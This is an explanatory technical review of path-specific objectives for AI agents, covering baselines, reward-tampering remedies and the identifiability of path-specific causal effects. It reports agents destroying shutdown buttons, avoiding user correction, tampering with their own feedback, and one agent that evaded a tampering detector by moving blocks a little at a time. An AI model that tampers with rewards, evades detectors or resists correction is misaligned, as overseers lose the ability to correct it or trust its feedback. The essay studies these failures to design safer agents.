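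A path-specific objective excludes only effects that pass through the delicate state, so the agent can still plan far ahead through the robust state. *MONA* (2025) uses the same incentive theorem to analyse a less selective restriction. Its agents receive the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's approval, with no credit for later rewards, so they have no control incentive on any later state, delicate or robust.

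### The ice-cream example in full

The delicate state in the ice-cream example is the person's position, which is either the path or the river. The agent has three moves:

- The long way pays 1 and ends the run.
- The short way pays 10 and ends the run if the person is in the river. If the person is on the path, it pays nothing and the agent stays where it was.
- Pushing pays 0 and moves the person from the path to the river.

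In a baseline where the agent leaves the person alone, the recording is "path" at every step. The table shows what four plans earn when the person starts on the path. In the last column, each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9.

| Plan | Ordinary return | Return with −11 for pushing | Path-specific score | Path-specific score with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long way at once | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
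| Try the short way, then long way | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Push, then long way | 1 | −10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Push, then short way | 10 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The standard agent pushes the person and takes the short way for 10. The penalty of 11 prevents this by reducing that plan's value to −1. Any penalty above 9, the difference between the two rewards, would work, but the designer has to know that difference. If the cold ice cream were worth 20, an agent facing the same penalty would push the person and get 9, which is still more than 1.

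The path-specific agent doesn't need such a number. Because the person's position is set to "path", the short way is always blocked and gives no reward, however good the ice cream is. The agent therefore gets a reward of 1 instead of 10. Farquhar and colleagues consider this low return correct because the reward function never fully described what the designers cared about.

However, the path-specific scores allow a tie. If steps carry no penalty, pushing and then going the long way scores 1, the same as going the long way at once. Farquhar and colleagues report that their agent always takes the long way, and explain that it does so because the short way scores zero. This explains why the agent would not plan to push and then take the short way, but not why it would not push and then take the long way.

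The tie matters because the agent would not carry out the rest of that plan. Once it has pushed, the person is in the river. If the designer then recomputes the baseline from the current position, the new recording is "river", and the short way scores 10. Like the standard agent, an agent that broke the tie in favour of pushing would therefore push the person in and collect the ice cream, even though it never had a reason to push.

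Discounting breaks the tie, as the last column shows, because pushing first delays the reward by a step. Any discount factor below 1 is enough. So is any penalty c for each move, since going the long way at once scores 1 − c and pushing first scores 1 − 2c. The standard agent still pushes unless the discount factor is at most 0.1 or the penalty is at least 9. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the two plans' scores differ by only 0.01, and an agent that learns its scores from noisy samples could easily rank the plans in the wrong order.

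These remedies also work only when pushing uses up a step that the agent could have saved. Suppose there is an even chance that the person will slip into the river on their own during the next step, and no chance after that. The recording now contains the slip half the time, so the agent does better to wait a step and see whether it happens. Waiting scores ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5 before discounting. Pushing during that step also scores 5.5, because the push doesn't affect the recording, and discounting or a penalty per move lowers both scores equally. A tiny penalty for pushing itself would break this tie, whereas the standard agent needed a penalty above 9, but the designer can add such a penalty only if they can specify the harmful act.

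If the person has already fallen in by accident, the recording is "river" and the agent takes the short way, which scores 10, compared with 1 for the long way. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with an agent that makes a random move 10% of the time. It sometimes pushes the person by mistake and then deliberately takes the short way.

They report an expected return of 1.43 for this agent. Direct calculation gives about 1.30 if the random move can be any of the three, and about 1.45 if it is always one of the two that the agent did not intend. The reported figure may be an average over simulated runs. They report 0.9 for the return that includes the penalty, and both assumptions about the random move give roughly that. An agent that stuck to the long way even after an accidental push would do worse, scoring about 0.6 if random moves come from all three, and ignoring the open path wouldn't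 help the person, who is already in the water by then.

### Taylor's one-step proposal

Taylor's earlier version of the idea, in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, starts from a single decision. Let A be the agent's action, B the variable it should ignore and C the outcome that its utility depends on. Taylor scores a way of choosing actions d′ against another way of choosing them, d:

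v(d′; d) = E[U(C)], with A drawn from d, A′ from d′, B from P(B | do(A)) and C from P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

A sets the value of B and A′ sets everything else, like the baseline action and the candidate action, respectively, in Proposition 1. But Taylor has no separate baseline. A choice d is optimal if no d′ scores better than d when d sets B, so the agent's own behaviour determines the value at which B is held.

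Taylor tries this on a game with a shutdown button. The agent should make paperclips if nobody presses the button and shut down if somebody does. It has four actions:

| Action | Button as a result | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Unpressed | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Pressed | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Pressed, by a human | 10 | 0 |
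| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | Unpressed | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary maximiser destroys the button and gets 9. Under Taylor's rule, no single action is optimal. If the agent shuts down, the button stays unpressed, and making paperclips would have scored higher. If it makes 10 paperclips, a human presses the button, and shutting down would have scored higher. The only solution is to choose between these two actions at random. If the human presses the button with probability p, shutting down scores 10p and making 10 paperclips scores 10(1 − p), so the agent is indifferent at p = ½.

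The agent neither presses the button nor destroys it, which is what Taylor wanted. But the mixture earns nothing, even though it scores 5. Half the time the agent shuts down without being asked and makes no paperclips, and the other half it makes 10 and the human presses the button. The score is 5 because it pairs each action with a button state that often came from the other action.

Using the agent's own behaviour as the baseline would also permit the push in the ice-cream example. For games with several steps, Taylor treats a whole plan as one action. If the agent pushes and then takes the short way, the recording is "path" at the first step and "river" at the second. No plan scores more than 10 against that recording, and this plan scores exactly 10, so it is optimal by Taylor's rule. Discounting doesn't help, because the agent has to wait a step for the path to clear whether it pushes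 or not. Going the long way is also optimal, so the rule permits either plan.

A comment under Taylor's post describes another difference. A coin toss decides whether someone will press a button, and the agent sees the coin before making a paperclip or a staple. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it isn't, and anything else is worth nothing. The agent can't affect the button and should follow the coin, for an average of 2.5. Taylor's formula draws the button from a separate run with its own coin, so the coin the agent saw gives no information about that button. The agent therefore always makes paperclips and averages 1.5. In Proposition 1, both runs share the same noise, so the coin in the recording is the one the agent saw, and the agent follows it.

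It also matters that the formula sets B by intervention. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to Taylor, considers averaging over outcomes conditional on each value of B, with fixed probabilities for those values. A later comment on the reply points out that the agent could exploit this by entering a lottery and arranging for the button to be pressed if it loses. Conditional on the button being unpressed, the agent must have won, so that part of the score is calculated as if winning were certain. If the formula instead sets the button by intervention, the button's state gives no evidence about the lottery, and the agent gains nothing from the arrangement.

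Intervening on the button also creates a problem, because the agent then plans for situations in which the button's state doesn't match what people are trying to do with it. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes two consequences. The agent would accept bets that make sense only if pushing a button has nothing to do with whether it goes down. It would also prepare for people who push the button, find that it doesn't work and resort to bombs. Since bombs would interfere with its goal, the agent would have a reason to stop people from using them, perhaps through psychological manipulation. In a causal influence diagram, people's wish to stop the agent affects utility through the bombs as well as through the button. Cutting the arrows into the button leaves the route through the bombs open, so the designer would have to treat that wish as delicate too.

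In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) classify Taylor's approach as a path-specific objective and compare it with the older method of utility indifference, which gives the agent a compensating reward when someone tells it to shut down, so that it has no preference between instructions. Both methods remove the incentive to influence the instruction. An agent with Taylor's objective also has reason to prepare for either instruction and to avoid building helpers that would ignore a shutdown order. But Carey and Everitt point out that it has no reason to inform the human properly. Its score treats the instruction as fixed, so the agent gains nothing by helping the human make a better-informed choice. A chatbot with this objective could stay silent about facts that would make its user want to switch it off.

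## Choosing what the forbidden variable is held at

A path-specific objective scores an action as if the delicate state had followed a baseline course, and the designer has to choose that baseline. Two agents with the same diagram and permitted arrows can behave quite differently if their designers choose different baselines.

### Three baselines

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to choose z̄, the value at which the designer holds the delicate state n steps after the current time step t. The current robust and delicate states are sₜ and zₜ.

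- With a trusted policy π̄, the designer draws z̄ from P(Zₜ₊ₙ | sₜ, zₜ, π̄), the distribution the delicate state would have if π̄ chose every action from now on.
- With a drift rule P̂, the designer draws z̄ from P̂(Zₜ₊ₙ | sₜ, zₜ), which describes how the state tends to change by itself.
- With a frozen state, z̄ = zₜ.

If z̄ were simply whatever the agent's own actions produced, the result would be the ordinary objective, with all its incentives intact.

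Suppose an agent plans a news site's posts a week ahead. A user currently clicks on one football post in five, but the World Cup is about to start and will raise that to three in five whatever the agent does. With a frozen state, the agent plans for one in five and shows too little football. With a drift rule based on earlier tournaments, it plans for three in five. With a trusted policy, the designer simulates the week, including the tournament and the posts that policy would have shown.

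Farquhar and colleagues consider the trusted policy the most principled choice and regard the other two as heuristics. The trusted policy is also the most demanding choice, because the designer needs a simulator good enough to show how the whole system would have evolved under that policy. The policy must also be trustworthy, since any influence it has on the delicate state counts as natural in the baseline. If the site used last year's recommender as its trusted policy, and that recommender hardened people's opinions, the new agent could benefit from hardened opinions as though they had arisen naturally. It's not obvious what policy would be harmless for a recommender, since even randomly chosen posts can change people's minds.

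A drift rule requires only knowledge of how the state usually changes, not a simulator or a trusted policy. But if engineers fit the rule to records of people who were using the current recommender, the rule will include that recommender's influence. The click model that kept rewarding opinion-shifting posts had the same flaw.

Freezing the variable at its initial value requires only a measurement, and it works when the variable would change little over the agent's planning period. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) uses this baseline in its proposal for a safer recommender, which relies on a model of users' original opinions.

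Designers also have to decide when to freeze the state. Farquhar and colleagues' formula uses its present value, but their recommender simulation uses its value at the start of training. With the present value, the agent adapts to every change in the state, including changes it caused by accident, so a series of small side effects can move the baseline far from its original value. Using the starting value prevents this, but the agent gradually becomes less suited to its users as they change. The same choice arises with a trusted policy, which the designer can simulate from the present state or from the original one.

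### Cats and pandas

Suppose a recommender shows a user five posts in order, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. They click on each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on the first panda post with probability 0.4, but that post makes them a panda enthusiast, who clicks on every panda post after it.

Five cat posts bring 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97 clicks on average. Five panda posts bring five clicks with probability 0.4 and none otherwise, an average of 2.0. An agent that maximises clicks therefore shows pandas, even though the user starts out preferring cats.

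If we hold the user's opinion at its present value, the score for five panda posts becomes 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.66, while the score for cats is still 0.97. The agent therefore shows cats, and the site gets about one fewer click per user.

This result depends on the user initially preferring cats. If they clicked on a first panda post with probability 0.6, five panda posts would score about 1.38 with the opinion frozen. The agent would then show panda posts and, as a side effect, turn the user into a panda enthusiast. The same would happen if the site had only panda posts.

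The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose the site's current system always shows pandas, and the designer adopts that system as the trusted policy. In the simulated baseline, a user who clicks on the first panda post becomes an enthusiast. Five panda posts then score their full 2.0 again, while cats still score 0.97, so the objective no longer protects the user's opinion.

### Keeping the baseline out of the agent's reach

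Farquhar and colleagues require that the baseline z̄ not depend on anything the agent's current action affects. Otherwise, the diagram has a new path from the action through z̄ to the reward, and the incentive returns.

This rule is easy to break by accident. Suppose the site freezes the user's opinion just after the first of the five posts instead of just before it. If the first post is about pandas and the user clicks, the site records them as an enthusiast and assumes they will click on the other four. Five panda posts then score 0.4 × 5 = 2.0, the same as with no freezing. The held value can also depend on the post indirectly, for instance if a drift rule uses the length of the user's visit and the post affects how long they stay.

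A similar leak can occur during training. A Q-learner estimates the value of an action partly from the value of the next state. If the designer refreezes the person's position at whatever it is in that next state, the estimated value of pushing them into the river includes the reward of 10 for then taking the short way. To avoid this, the designer has to hold the position at "path" throughout the calculation for one decision and update it only when the agent makes its next real decision.

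Farquhar and colleagues add that the baseline should not depend on the policy the agent is currently learning, because if it did, the usual proofs that training converges would no longer apply. Taylor's paperclip game, in which no single action was optimal, had a baseline that depended on the agent's policy.

### When the forbidden variable is the reward function

Researchers chose baselines before anyone described them in these terms, mostly to stop agents from tampering with their rewards. In these cases, the delicate state is the reward function or the process that produces it.

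*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the options with an envelope that contains the agent's reward function. If the agent has to maximise whatever the envelope contained an hour ago, it can't change its goal, because that reward function is already fixed. If it has to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write in a goal of its own. A third option is to have it maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still put a new message in the envelope, but it would gain nothing from it. This option uses a trusted policy, which is to do nothing.

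In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyse the frozen version, which they call current-reward-function optimisation and trace to 2007 work by Jürgen Schmidhuber. Let Θₜ be the reward function in force at time t. An ordinary agent adds up R(Sₜ; Θₜ), so it can gain by changing Θₜ. At time k, the modified agent instead adds up R(Sₜ; Θₖ), judging all future states by the reward function in force at time k.

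In one example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Walking past the user corrects the mistake, and standing on certain tiles lets the agent change the reward function. An ordinary agent does best by making both rocks and diamonds rewarding and then collecting everything.

An agent that judges the future by its present reward function will still avoid the user and keep collecting rocks if it expects its later actions to follow whatever reward function it has by then, because a corrected agent would stop collecting rocks. To remove this incentive, the agent has to plan as if its later actions will also follow the present reward function. It then has no reason to avoid the user, so it walks past, receives the correction and collects diamonds. Farquhar and colleagues' objective removes the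 incentive in this way, because the held value replaces the delicate state wherever the agent's later policy would observe it.

Everitt and colleagues also analyse a trusted-policy version, which they call counterfactual reward. The agent maximises the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. It can predict that the user would have corrected the mistake, so it pursues diamonds from the start, whereas an agent with a frozen reward function pursues rocks until the user makes the correction.

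The drawback of this foresight is that the agent may ignore real corrections. Suppose the agent scratches the floor while pushing diamonds, and the user adds a penalty for scratches. If the agent had stayed beside the user, it would have scratched nothing and the user would never have added the penalty, so the agent disregards it. The agent also has a reason to find out what its reward function would have been. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent might forcefully interrogate the user. They suggest combining the two approaches by freezing the process that predicts the reward function. The agent can then plan for corrections, but has no reason to stop the user from replacing the process if it goes wrong.

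Armstrong and colleagues tested a trusted-policy baseline on agents that learn their reward function by asking. In their small grid world, an agent asks its mother or father whether to become a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1. Each move reduces the total reward by 0.1. An ordinary agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and if it asks neither, it treats the two careers as equally likely to be right. The modified agent adopts the answer it would have heard if it had gone straight to its mother.

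When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoids asking. It takes the banker's money and credits itself with 4.9, which is half of the 10, minus the cost of a move. Judged by the mother's answer, it earns −0.1. The modified agent, which can predict the answer, becomes a doctor and earns 0.9. When the parents' answers are independent and equally likely to be either career, the ordinary agent asks the father because he is closer. It expects 5.2 but earns 2.45 when judged by the mother's answer. The modified agent walks further to ask the mother and earns 5.0.

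These comparisons favour the modified agent partly by construction. The mother's answer is correct only because the trusted policy goes to her, and the father's would be correct if the policy went to him instead. The baseline stops the agent from seeking out an easy goal, but someone still has to decide whom the agent should listen to.

Armstrong and colleagues also show that keeping the odds of each reward function the same isn't enough. In their example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's reward is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is still one half, but the agent now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier. The baseline therefore has to preserve the link between the toss and the reward function. A value drawn at random from a drift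 rule could lose a link like this even if the rule's odds were correct.

Their stricter condition, uninfluenceable learning, requires the reward function to depend only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot affect. They concede that designers must then settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. A learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly fail the condition.

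### Decoupled approval

The methods so far need a model that predicts what would have happened under the baseline. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gets a similar effect without such a model. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other. Training then adjusts the policy using that rating.

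Suppose the supervisor gives 1 for doing the task and 0 for tampering, and tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives at that step. An ordinary agent gets 1 for doing the task and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. An agent with decoupled approval that takes each action half the time gets ratings that are 10 too high half the time, whichever action it asks about. Its average rating is 6 when it asks about the task and 5 when it asks about tampering, and the difference of 1 matches the supervisor's real preference.

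The general proof is just as short. Let δ(k) be the supervisor's true rating of the action k that the agent asked about, c the corruption and π(k) the probability of choosing k in the current state. One common training method, the policy gradient, changes the policy in proportion to the rating times the gradient of log π(k). Because k and c are independent, the average change is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)].

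The last factor is always zero because the action probabilities sum to 1, so the corruption has no effect on the average update.

Farquhar and colleagues classify this as a trusted-policy baseline in which the trusted policy is the agent's own policy, sampled a second time. The baseline therefore changes as the agent learns, which they otherwise advise against. Uesato and colleagues address this problem by proving convergence separately for a Q-learning version of their method.

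The method was tested in REALab, a simulated 3D world that stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, so the agent can change its feedback by moving them. The task was to collect small apples worth 1 each, then unlock a door and take a large apple worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent observed ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

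| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, with no way to corrupt them | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the improvement came from approval alone. The approval agents maximise only the immediate rating, so they have no reason to look for the blocks, though they do tamper when they come across them. Decoupling cut the remaining tampering by half or more. The agent in the last row couldn't gain from moving the blocks and presumably did so by accident, so its 6% is a useful reference point.

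Uesato and colleagues also tried penalising tampering, using a detector that had caught every instance of it in an earlier agent. The new agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, which often evaded the detector. The agent tampered in 84% of episodes.

The results are averages over only two training runs, and the supervisor was a neural network trained on the true rewards, which a human supervisor could not match. The proof also assumes that tampering raises all ratings equally, so it fails for actions that raise only their own ratings, which Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandising. An example would be an assistant persuading its user that persuasion is good. The experiments date from 2020, and later methods such as *MONA* (2025) also rely on approval.

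### Counterfactual planning

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) describes a more general way to build such agents. Holtman draws one diagram of the real world, in which the agent acts and learns, and another of a planning world that the designer has deliberately made inaccurate. The agent finds the best action in the planning world and performs it in the real one.

In Holtman's main example, people can update an agent's reward function through an input terminal. The agent starts with a reward of 1 for each paperclip. It can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to install a function that gives a reward of 10^10000 at every step. If the planning world is accurate, installing the new function gives the agent far more reward. Holtman therefore redraws the planning world's arrows so that the terminal's present signal determines all future rewards. Both options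 then lead to the same reward at the next step, so making paperclips is better by the reward of 10 it gives now.

This is the frozen-state baseline again. Holtman also deletes the arrows from the terminal's later signals to the agent's later actions, just as Everitt and colleagues' agent plans as if its reward function will never change. A designer can also choose a planning world without trying to guess what would naturally have happened. For example, Holtman's agent with a stop button plans in a world where pressing the button has no effect, and another of his agents plans in a world that ends after a fixed number of steps.

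Such edits can cause the same trouble as a shutdown button that people discover doesn't work. In Holtman's simulations of a closely related agent, the people in the planning world have no working terminal, and they physically attack the agent.

The designer must also choose carefully which variable to hold. Holtman's agent is indifferent to the signal from the terminal, but the terminal itself is made of metal, which the agent could turn into paperclips. Holtman's remedy is to put the terminal far from the factory and keep a cheaper supply of scrap metal close by.

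## Estimating an effect along some paths only

After the designer chooses the permitted arrows and the baseline, someone still has to calculate each action's score. The score depends on what the same user would do under two different actions, but nobody can show a user two posts at the same moment and observe both outcomes. Averages over many users are enough to estimate the score for some choices of permitted arrows, but for others no experiment can determine it, even if the experimenter can set every variable.

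### Two models that agree on every experiment

*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) proves which path-specific effects can be determined from experiments. The proof uses a pair of small models, which we can retell as a story about a recommender.

A site sends each user either a short post or a long one. Anyone who finishes a post comes away with a hardened opinion. Users return the next day if they finished the post or hold a hardened opinion, and otherwise they return with probability ½. The graph has four arrows:

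- post → finishing
- finishing → opinion
- finishing → return
- opinion → return

The designer allows the route post → finishing → return, forbids post → finishing → opinion → return, and uses the short post as the baseline. The long post's score is then the chance that a user would return if they finished or abandoned the post as they would the long one, but held the opinion that the short one would have given them.

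Suppose experiments show that two-thirds of users finish the short post and one-third finish the long one. These figures fit a "taste" model, in which every user finishes exactly one of the two posts. They also fit a "patience" model, in which anyone who would finish the long post would finish the short one too.

| Model | Share of users | Finishes short post | Finishes long post | Chance of return in the long post's score |
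|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 1/3 | No | Yes | 1 |
| Taste | 2/3 | Yes | No | 1 |
| Patience | 1/3 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Patience | 1/3 | Yes | No | 1 |
| Patience | 1/3 | No | No | ½ |

The long post scores 1 in the taste model and 5/6 in the patience model, while the short post scores 5/6 in both. If the designer subtracts 1/12 from the long post's score because it takes more of the user's time, the agent should send the long post in the taste model and the short post in the patience model.

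An experimenter could send either post, force users to finish it or stop them, or implant an opinion, and would see the same frequencies in both models. The models differ only in which users would finish both posts. Sending one post after the other doesn't help, because the first changes the user. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, describe the kind of trial that would reveal such facts, in which the experimenter observes a person under one treatment, puts everything back as it was, and then observes the same person under the other. They note that this is rarely possible.

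### The recanting witness

The trouble comes from the variable for finishing, which needs two values in the same calculation. It takes its long-post value on the way to the user's return and its short-post value on the way to their opinion. Avin and colleagues call a variable like this a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. Let G be the whole graph and g the part that contains the permitted paths. A variable W, other than the action itself, is a recanting witness if all of these hold:

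- g contains a directed path from the action to W;
- g contains a directed path from W to the outcome;
- G contains another directed path from W to the outcome that is not in g.

Experiments can't determine the path-specific effect if the graph has a recanting witness. Otherwise, they can, provided that the variables' noise terms are independent of each other.

With a single time step, the designer only has to cut the arrow from the action to the delicate state, so no later variable needs two values. In the general multi-step diagram of Farquhar and colleagues, the robust state S₁ does need two values, because the action changes it and it affects later rewards both through permitted arrows and through the delicate state Z₂. Their paper appears to state the criterion backwards. It says that the effect is unidentifiable if and only if there is *no* such variable, but then gives S₁ as an example,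 which makes sense only under the original criterion.

One exception is a witness with no noise, as in the ice-cream example when every move works as intended. Experiments then reveal both of its values. Avin and colleagues also mention linear models. If the site's reward were one point for finishing plus one point for a hardened opinion, the long post would score 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 in both models, because a sum of averages doesn't depend on which users finish what.

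Many time steps alone don't prevent estimation. *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (Ou, He and Nabi, 2026) shows how to estimate effects over repeated treatments when each intermediate variable needs only one version of the treatment history. The paper applies the method to the Framingham Heart Study to estimate how much of sustained smoking's effect on blood pressure runs through body mass index.

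A designer could therefore get rid of the witness by cutting fewer arrows. In the general diagram, the designer would cut the arrows from actions to the delicate state but leave those from the robust state to the delicate state. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) does something similar in medicine. It estimates only the effect that goes from a treatment straight to one mediator and on to the outcome, with the witness held at a single value throughout. For an AI agent, though, leaving the arrows from the robust state in place restores the incentive to reach the delicate state through the robust one.

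### What a simulator can settle

Running the same simulated user twice with the same noise always produces an estimate of the effect. The estimate is correct if the simulator is the environment the agent will act in, such as a video game. If engineers fitted the simulator to records of real users, the estimate depends partly on how the engineers happened to use random numbers in the program.

Suppose the program draws a number u between 0 and 1 for each user. Here are three ways to write the next lines:

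| Finishes short post if | Finishes long post if | Long post's score |
|---|---|---|
| u < 2/3 | u < 1/3 | 5/6 |
| u < 2/3 | u > 2/3 | 1 |
| u < 2/3 | a fresh random number < 1/3 | 8/9 |

All three programs reproduce every experiment perfectly. A programmer would probably write the first program without noticing that it assumes the patience model. That model seems reasonable for long and short posts, but it's much less clear whether one political message would sway the same people as another.

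Farquhar and colleagues suggest that independence between counterfactuals, which one can assume in a simulator, would make the effects identifiable. The usual form of that assumption, independent noise for different variables, isn't enough when there is a recanting witness. Both the taste model and the patience model satisfy it, but it doesn't specify the joint distribution of two possible values of the *same* variable.

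### Assumptions across worlds

Independence between different variables does matter in the one-step case. Let M be the intermediate variable, Y the outcome, a the candidate action and ā the baseline. If M and Y have no common causes in the usual sense, the standard formula for the average outcome under a, with M as it would have been under ā, is

Σₘ E[Y | a, m] · P(m | ā).

The estimate uses the frequency of each m among people who received ā and the average outcome at that m among people who received a. It works if Y(a, m) is independent of M(ā). Statisticians call this assumption cross-world independence because the two values can't both be observed in the same person.

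Andrews and Didelez give an example of how it could fail without any sign in the data. A researcher wants to know how much knee replacement improves quality of life other than by making people walk faster. A gene might both damage natural knee joints and cause bad scarring after surgery. The gene no longer affects walking speed in people who have the operation, because their joint is artificial, and it causes no surgical scars in people who don't have it. So within either group, the gene doesn't confound the relationship between walking speed and quality of life. But a person who would have walked slowly without surgery is also likely to scar badly after it, and the formula doesn't account for this link. Nobody has found a gene with exactly these properties, though Andrews and Didelez think one could exist.

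Researchers who doubt an assumption of this kind can vary it and see how much the answer changes. Ou and colleagues provide such a sensitivity analysis. Researchers can also drop the assumption and calculate bounds. In the two-post example, given the known finishing rates, the share of users who would finish neither post could be anything from 0 to 1/3. The long post's score must therefore lie between 5/6 and 1, so it is at least as good as the short post. But if the long post carries a penalty of 1/12, we can't tell from the bounds which one to send. A cautious designer could train the agent on the lower bound, so that it gets credit only for gains that hold in every compatible model. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, warn that such bounds are often wide.

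### Effects that are easier to measure

Medical statisticians have also replaced path-specific effects with quantities that experiments can measure. One is the interventional effect, which is defined by giving each person a randomly drawn value of the intermediate variable instead of their own. Here, each user who receives the long post would get an opinion drawn at random from those that the short post produces. The long post then gets a score of 8/9 in both models. An experiment can measure this score, but it isn't the true path-specific score in either model.

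Ou and colleagues attribute a further objection to Miles, that an interventional effect can be nonzero even when the path affects nobody. Suppose posts change the opinions of half the users, but those users' clicks don't depend on their opinions. The other half click according to their opinions, which posts never change. Posts therefore don't affect anyone's clicks by changing their opinions. But the interventional effect uses randomly drawn opinions, so some users in the second half are given opinions from the first half, and their clicks change.

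A newer version, the recanting-twin effect, replaces the witness with a random draw on only some paths. It is zero whenever a path carries no effect for anyone. In *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, Le, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared it with the true path-specific effect in 320 simulated settings across four scenarios. The two had opposite signs in 5% to 43% of cases, depending on the scenario, and ranked the paths differently in 15% to 56%. The results depended heavily on the correlation between the witness's two potential values, which no experiment can measure. The paper also proves that the two effects are equal if the outcome is linear and the witness and mediator don't interact.

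If the estimated effect has the wrong sign, the agent could prefer an action that scores below the baseline on the true objective, and more data of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

Another approach, separable effects, splits the treatment into parts that someone could administer separately, like the smoke and nicotine in a cigarette. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, point out that future trials could test claims about such effects. For example, a site might vary a post's headline and body independently. This looks like the most useful of the alternatives here for designers, because they often control how their product is put together.

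Robins and colleagues prove that separable effects closely match path-specific ones only when there's no recanting witness. In the two-post graph, a single arrow leaves the post, so separating the permitted route from the forbidden one would require splitting the act of finishing the post, not the post itself. Nabi and Benkeser add that the story behind the split has to be credible. It may be credible for a vaccine with distinct ingredients, but it's more contentious for many other treatments.

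### HIV treatment in Nigeria, and fair hiring

The HIV study by Nabi and colleagues applies this kind of estimation to real data, using records of more than 50,000 previously untreated patients on five standard drug regimens. The rules set treatment at the start and again after six months, to maximise patients' CD4 count, a measure of immune function, at the end of the first year. The main analysis holds both toxicity and adherence at the levels they would have under the reference drug. It covers two time steps, although Farquhar and colleagues describe the work as dealing with only one.

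The calculation avoids a recanting witness by cutting only the arrows from the drugs to toxicity and adherence. A patient's health after six months depends on the first drug and can affect later adherence. The calculation uses the same value of health in both places, so it still includes the effect along the path drug → health → adherence → outcome.

The table gives the estimated average log CD4 count, with 95% confidence intervals. The one-decision analyses measure it after six months.

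| Method | Decisions | Path-specific rule | Ordinary rule | Treatment patients received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-formula | 2 | 6.89 (5.76–7.10) | 6.79 (5.68–6.90) | 5.64 |
| Q-learning | 2 | 7.34 (6.10–7.55) | 6.89 (5.82–7.12) | 5.64 |
| Value search | 1 | 5.58 (5.54–5.62) | 5.56 (5.55–5.58) | 5.54 |
| G-estimation | 1 | 5.62 (5.50–5.67) | 5.79 (5.59–6.04) | 5.54 |

The path-specific rule does better in three of the four comparisons, though all the intervals overlap. This doesn't mean doctors should prefer it, because its figures are for patients who tolerate and take their drugs as they would the reference drug, and real patients on a harsher drug won't. Nabi and colleagues think the more effective drugs may sometimes be harder to take, which would explain the pattern.

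The two-decision estimates also look optimistic. If the logarithms are natural, the g-formula result implies a typical count of about 980 cells per cubic millimetre, compared with about 280 under the treatment patients received. The lower end of its interval is about 320. Nobody tested the rules on new patients.

The choice of objective changed who would get which drugs. In the value-search analysis, the path-specific rule gives one of the first three regimens to patients with a count below 550, while the ordinary rule does so only below 250.

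Path-specific fairness applies the same mathematics to a person's attributes instead of an agent's actions. Robins and colleagues, like Pearl before them, cite a 1996 American court opinion on recognising discrimination at work. The court asked whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been equal. A fair hiring program might thus be allowed to respond to gender through qualifications but not directly. The recanting witness problem can also arise here. If an applicant's school affects both their qualifications, which the program may use, and their address, which it may not, then school must take two values at once.

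### The longsword and the mace

Estimation can fail even without a recanting witness. Farquhar and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman (2021) with identifying one such problem, in a criticism of the proposal to score a recommender on the clicks it would get if users kept their original opinions.

In one example, an algorithm chooses opponents for new players of a mobile game and tries to maximise what those players spend. The game's longsword and mace are equally effective, but the mace is flashier and costs more. A new player who loses to a skilled opponent with a mace concludes that the mace is better and buys one. The designer objects to the algorithm influencing players this way, so the player's ranking of the weapons is treated as the delicate state. The objective holds that ranking at its original value.

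Losing to a mace also teaches the player how to use one, so ranking and skill always vary together. After a match against a longsword, the player has longsword skills and the original ranking, while after a match against a mace, the player has mace skills and ranks maces too highly. Computing the objective requires predicting what a player with mace skills and the *original* ranking would buy, but the data contain no such player.

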